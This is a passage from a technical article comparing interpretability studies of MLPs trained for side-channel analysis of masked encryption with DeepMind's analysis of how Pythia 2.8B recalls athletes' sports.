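| CHES_CTF | 4 layers of 40 neurons | epochs 15 to 40 and 70 to 85 | diagonals, then a grid of about nine steps | output followed the other share |
| ESHARD | 4 layers of 40 neurons | around epoch 4 | high and low weights separated | inferred shares closely matched the real ones |
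| ASCAD | 6 layers of 100 neurons | epochs 8 to 12, then smaller gains to 25 | two 3-by-3 grids | partial effect |

The ESHARD network never learned to tell even weights from odd. Its pattern was also tilted relative to the principal components, so Karayalçin and colleagues rotated the coordinates, fixed one, and rotated them back. Distributed alignment search does the same with a learned rotation.

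ASCAD behaved differently because the device's signal depends mostly on the lowest bits of each byte instead of its Hamming weight. The network also had 256 classes, one per byte value. The researchers trained a linear probe for each bit of the input and output bytes of a fixed substitution step in the encryption. The probes for the lowest two bits of each byte became far more accurate than the rest, which stayed around 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5. The input byte's lowest two bits became readable during the jump at epochs 8 to 12, and the output byte's lowest two bits over the following epochs.

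In the second layer, the first two principal components showed a grid for the input bits, and the next two showed a similar grid for the output bits. Two bits have four possible values, but two of those values produce nearly the same signal, so each grid was 3 by 3 instead of 4 by 4.

Patching the second-layer components for the input bits did not work. Karayalçin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first layer, and patching there did change the output. They don't explain the difference. Layer 3 gets all its input from layer 2, so layer 2 must have carried the necessary information in some other form, perhaps with the two shares already combined. A clear pattern in a plot was not enough to show that the network used those directions.

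Even the successful patches on ASCAD recovered only two or three of the four values of each share, and the recovered shares for the input bits did not combine to give the right label. The researchers could still explain most of the network's behaviour at a coarser level. They divided the 256 classes into 16 groups by the four readable bits and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the group. Spreading each prediction evenly over the classes in its group gave 2.47 bits of information about the label, compared with 2.58 for the network itself.

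The success depended partly on the researchers knowing beforehand that ESHARD leaks Hamming weights and strongly suspecting that CHES_CTF does too. They also studied only networks that had learned their task. Principal components depend on the arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron, so a network with the same function but different scales might not have shown the pattern as clearly.

In her bachelor's thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Attacks*, which Karayalçin co-supervised, Sips (2025) tested how well the approach carries over. She used a different 1,400-sample selection from ASCAD, a plain MLP with three layers of 20 neurons, and a convolutional network, and did no patching. In both networks, probes for the two lowest input bits reached only about 0.6. Clusters appeared in the principal components but were noisier than in the earlier study. Sips attributes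 the weaker patterns to differences in the data, the models or the training, which her experiments could not separate.

### Reducing a language model to five MLP blocks

At the end of 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an attempt to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model assigned more than 50% probability to the correct sport. They chose facts about people because the separate words in a name rarely determine the answer, so the model has to recognise "Michael" and "Jordan" together, for example.

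They simplified the model from both ends, starting with the output. For each attention head and MLP block, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Only a few components mattered, including a head in layer 16 that read the sport from the last word of the name. A head that always reads from the same position acts as a fixed linear map. Multiplying that map by the three unembedding rows for the sports gave a linear classifier that needed no training and classified 98 percent of the athletes correctly. This classifier is equivalent to a logit lens with the head's linear map applied before the unembedding.

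When applied to earlier layers, this classifier was about 90 percent accurate by layer 6. Removing the text before the name made little difference, and replacing the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average also had little effect. But removing either of the first two attention layers was catastrophic. Attention had therefore finished gathering the words of the name before most of the lookup began. With all these simplifications combined, the classifier was 85 percent accurate after layer 6 and up to 94 percent accurate with more layers kept.

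For names of two tokens, they could reduce the early layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. What remained was

`h = e_first + e_last`, followed by MLP blocks 2 to 6 with their skip connections, followed by a three-way linear readout

This is a residual MLP in the sense used throughout, but its weights come from a model trained on general text. It was 86 percent accurate on a filtered set of athletes, though the filtering may have slightly inflated that figure. If the model had guessed at random on 1,000 athletes, about 333 would have looked like known facts. The team set its 50 percent threshold to limit that effect.

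### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The five blocks can't just add evidence from the two names. In a purely additive network, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would sum to the same value as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Recalling a fact about a person requires something like a logical AND, which one neuron can compute as ReLU(michael + jordan - 1).

Google DeepMind tested two accounts of how the blocks do this. In the simpler one, "single-step detokenization", each neuron computes ANDs directly from the names of its own set of athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but such errors would average out across neurons. The blocks would work in parallel, and the same neurons would supply every fact about a person.

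Three experiments contradicted this account:

- The team cut the connections between pairs of blocks by replacing one block's contribution to another's input with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from block 2, so the blocks do build on one another.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, they removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on each fact. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts. The exception was the pair formed by his draft year and an Olympic year, which are both years.
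- They measured how much of the AND each neuron computed itself, using the quantity below.

`E(A and B) - E(not A and B) - E(A and not B) + E(neither)`

Here A means the first name is Michael, B means the surname is Jordan, and E is the neuron's average activation. The result is 0 for a neuron that adds its inputs, 1 for an AND and -1 for an OR. The team compared this value before and after each neuron's activation function. The activation functions accounted for a median of only 23 percent of the total effect reaching the layer-16 head, so earlier blocks had already computed much of the AND. The team warns that this measurement involved many subjective choices, though the result held up when they varied those choices.

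In the other account, "hash and lookup", the early blocks scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to those of all other names, and later blocks map these vectors to sports. A probe was already 50 percent accurate on the summed name vectors, against 33 percent for guessing, and improved fairly smoothly across layers, with its largest step between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling would have left the sport unreadable until the lookup started. The blocks also produced larger outputs for known names than for invented ones, while pure scrambling would treat both alike.

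A test of the scrambling supported the hypothesis. The team compared the average of a block's outputs for two athletes with the average after swapping their surnames. On a scale from 0 (the additive structure is intact) to 1 (it is gone), most blocks scored 0.6 to 0.7. Blocks with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, which suggests that training strengthened the effect.

That left a weaker version, in which early blocks mostly scramble but also pass on some information about the sport. The team could not find a test that would refute it. In one attempt, they removed the part of each athlete's vector that lay in the space spanned by the other 1,500 or so, then checked whether a neuron could still detect baseball players. It could, slightly, but this need not mean that individual facts were memorised. Each vector is noisy, so the removed space may not fully contain a shared "plays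 baseball" direction, and the neuron could have responded to what was left of it.

The clearest finding about a single neuron was incomplete. A neuron in layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to others, with an AUROC of 0.89. Fixing its activation at its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect came from amplifying a signal that earlier blocks had written. But on Wikipedia text, it also responded to "External" in "External links". The team thinks it mostly failed to reverse engineer the five blocks.

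Later researchers have instead constructed MLPs that store facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, start from the premise that it is still unclear how MLPs store facts, and build networks that store a chosen set of them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, give a formula for the weights that needs no gradient descent and, they report, stores facts at the best rate theoretically possible. These constructions show that a compact lookup table can have a mechanism people understand, but not whether Pythia's blocks use the same one.

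### How far the comparison goes

Analysis revealed a readable structure in the network without a residual stream, but little in the stack with one. The obvious explanation is the difference in tasks. The masked byte depends on two small numbers and a one-line rule, while athletes' sports follow no such rule. If the three sports were equally common and names gave no clue, listing them for 1,500 people would take about 2,400 bits, and no choice of coordinates would shorten the list. An analyst who finds the two shares can predict the network's answer for new traces, but knowing how the model recalls one athlete's sport helps very little with the next.

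The two teams also asked different questions. Karayalçin and colleagues looked for directions that the network uses and did not try to explain how its neurons combine the two shares into an answer. Google DeepMind's project did well at finding directions, since it located one for the sport in the residual stream and derived a classifier for the sport from the weights. It failed when it tried to explain the neurons.

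There are several other differences. The four-layer measurement networks had 160 hidden neurons and learned a single task. The five Pythia blocks have about 51,000 neurons, which the model also uses for everything else it does with text, and the researchers had only 1,500 facts to study them with. Any of these could make a network harder to explain.

The two cases show that a skip connection is neither necessary for finding directions that a network uses nor sufficient for explaining what its neurons do. They can't establish that the structure of the task made the difference. The ASCAD results are another reason for caution, because the same method worked less well on another plain MLP with only a slightly more complicated signal. A direct test would train plain and residual MLPs of equal size on both a masked-byte task and a table of arbitrary facts, then run the same analyses on all four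 networks.
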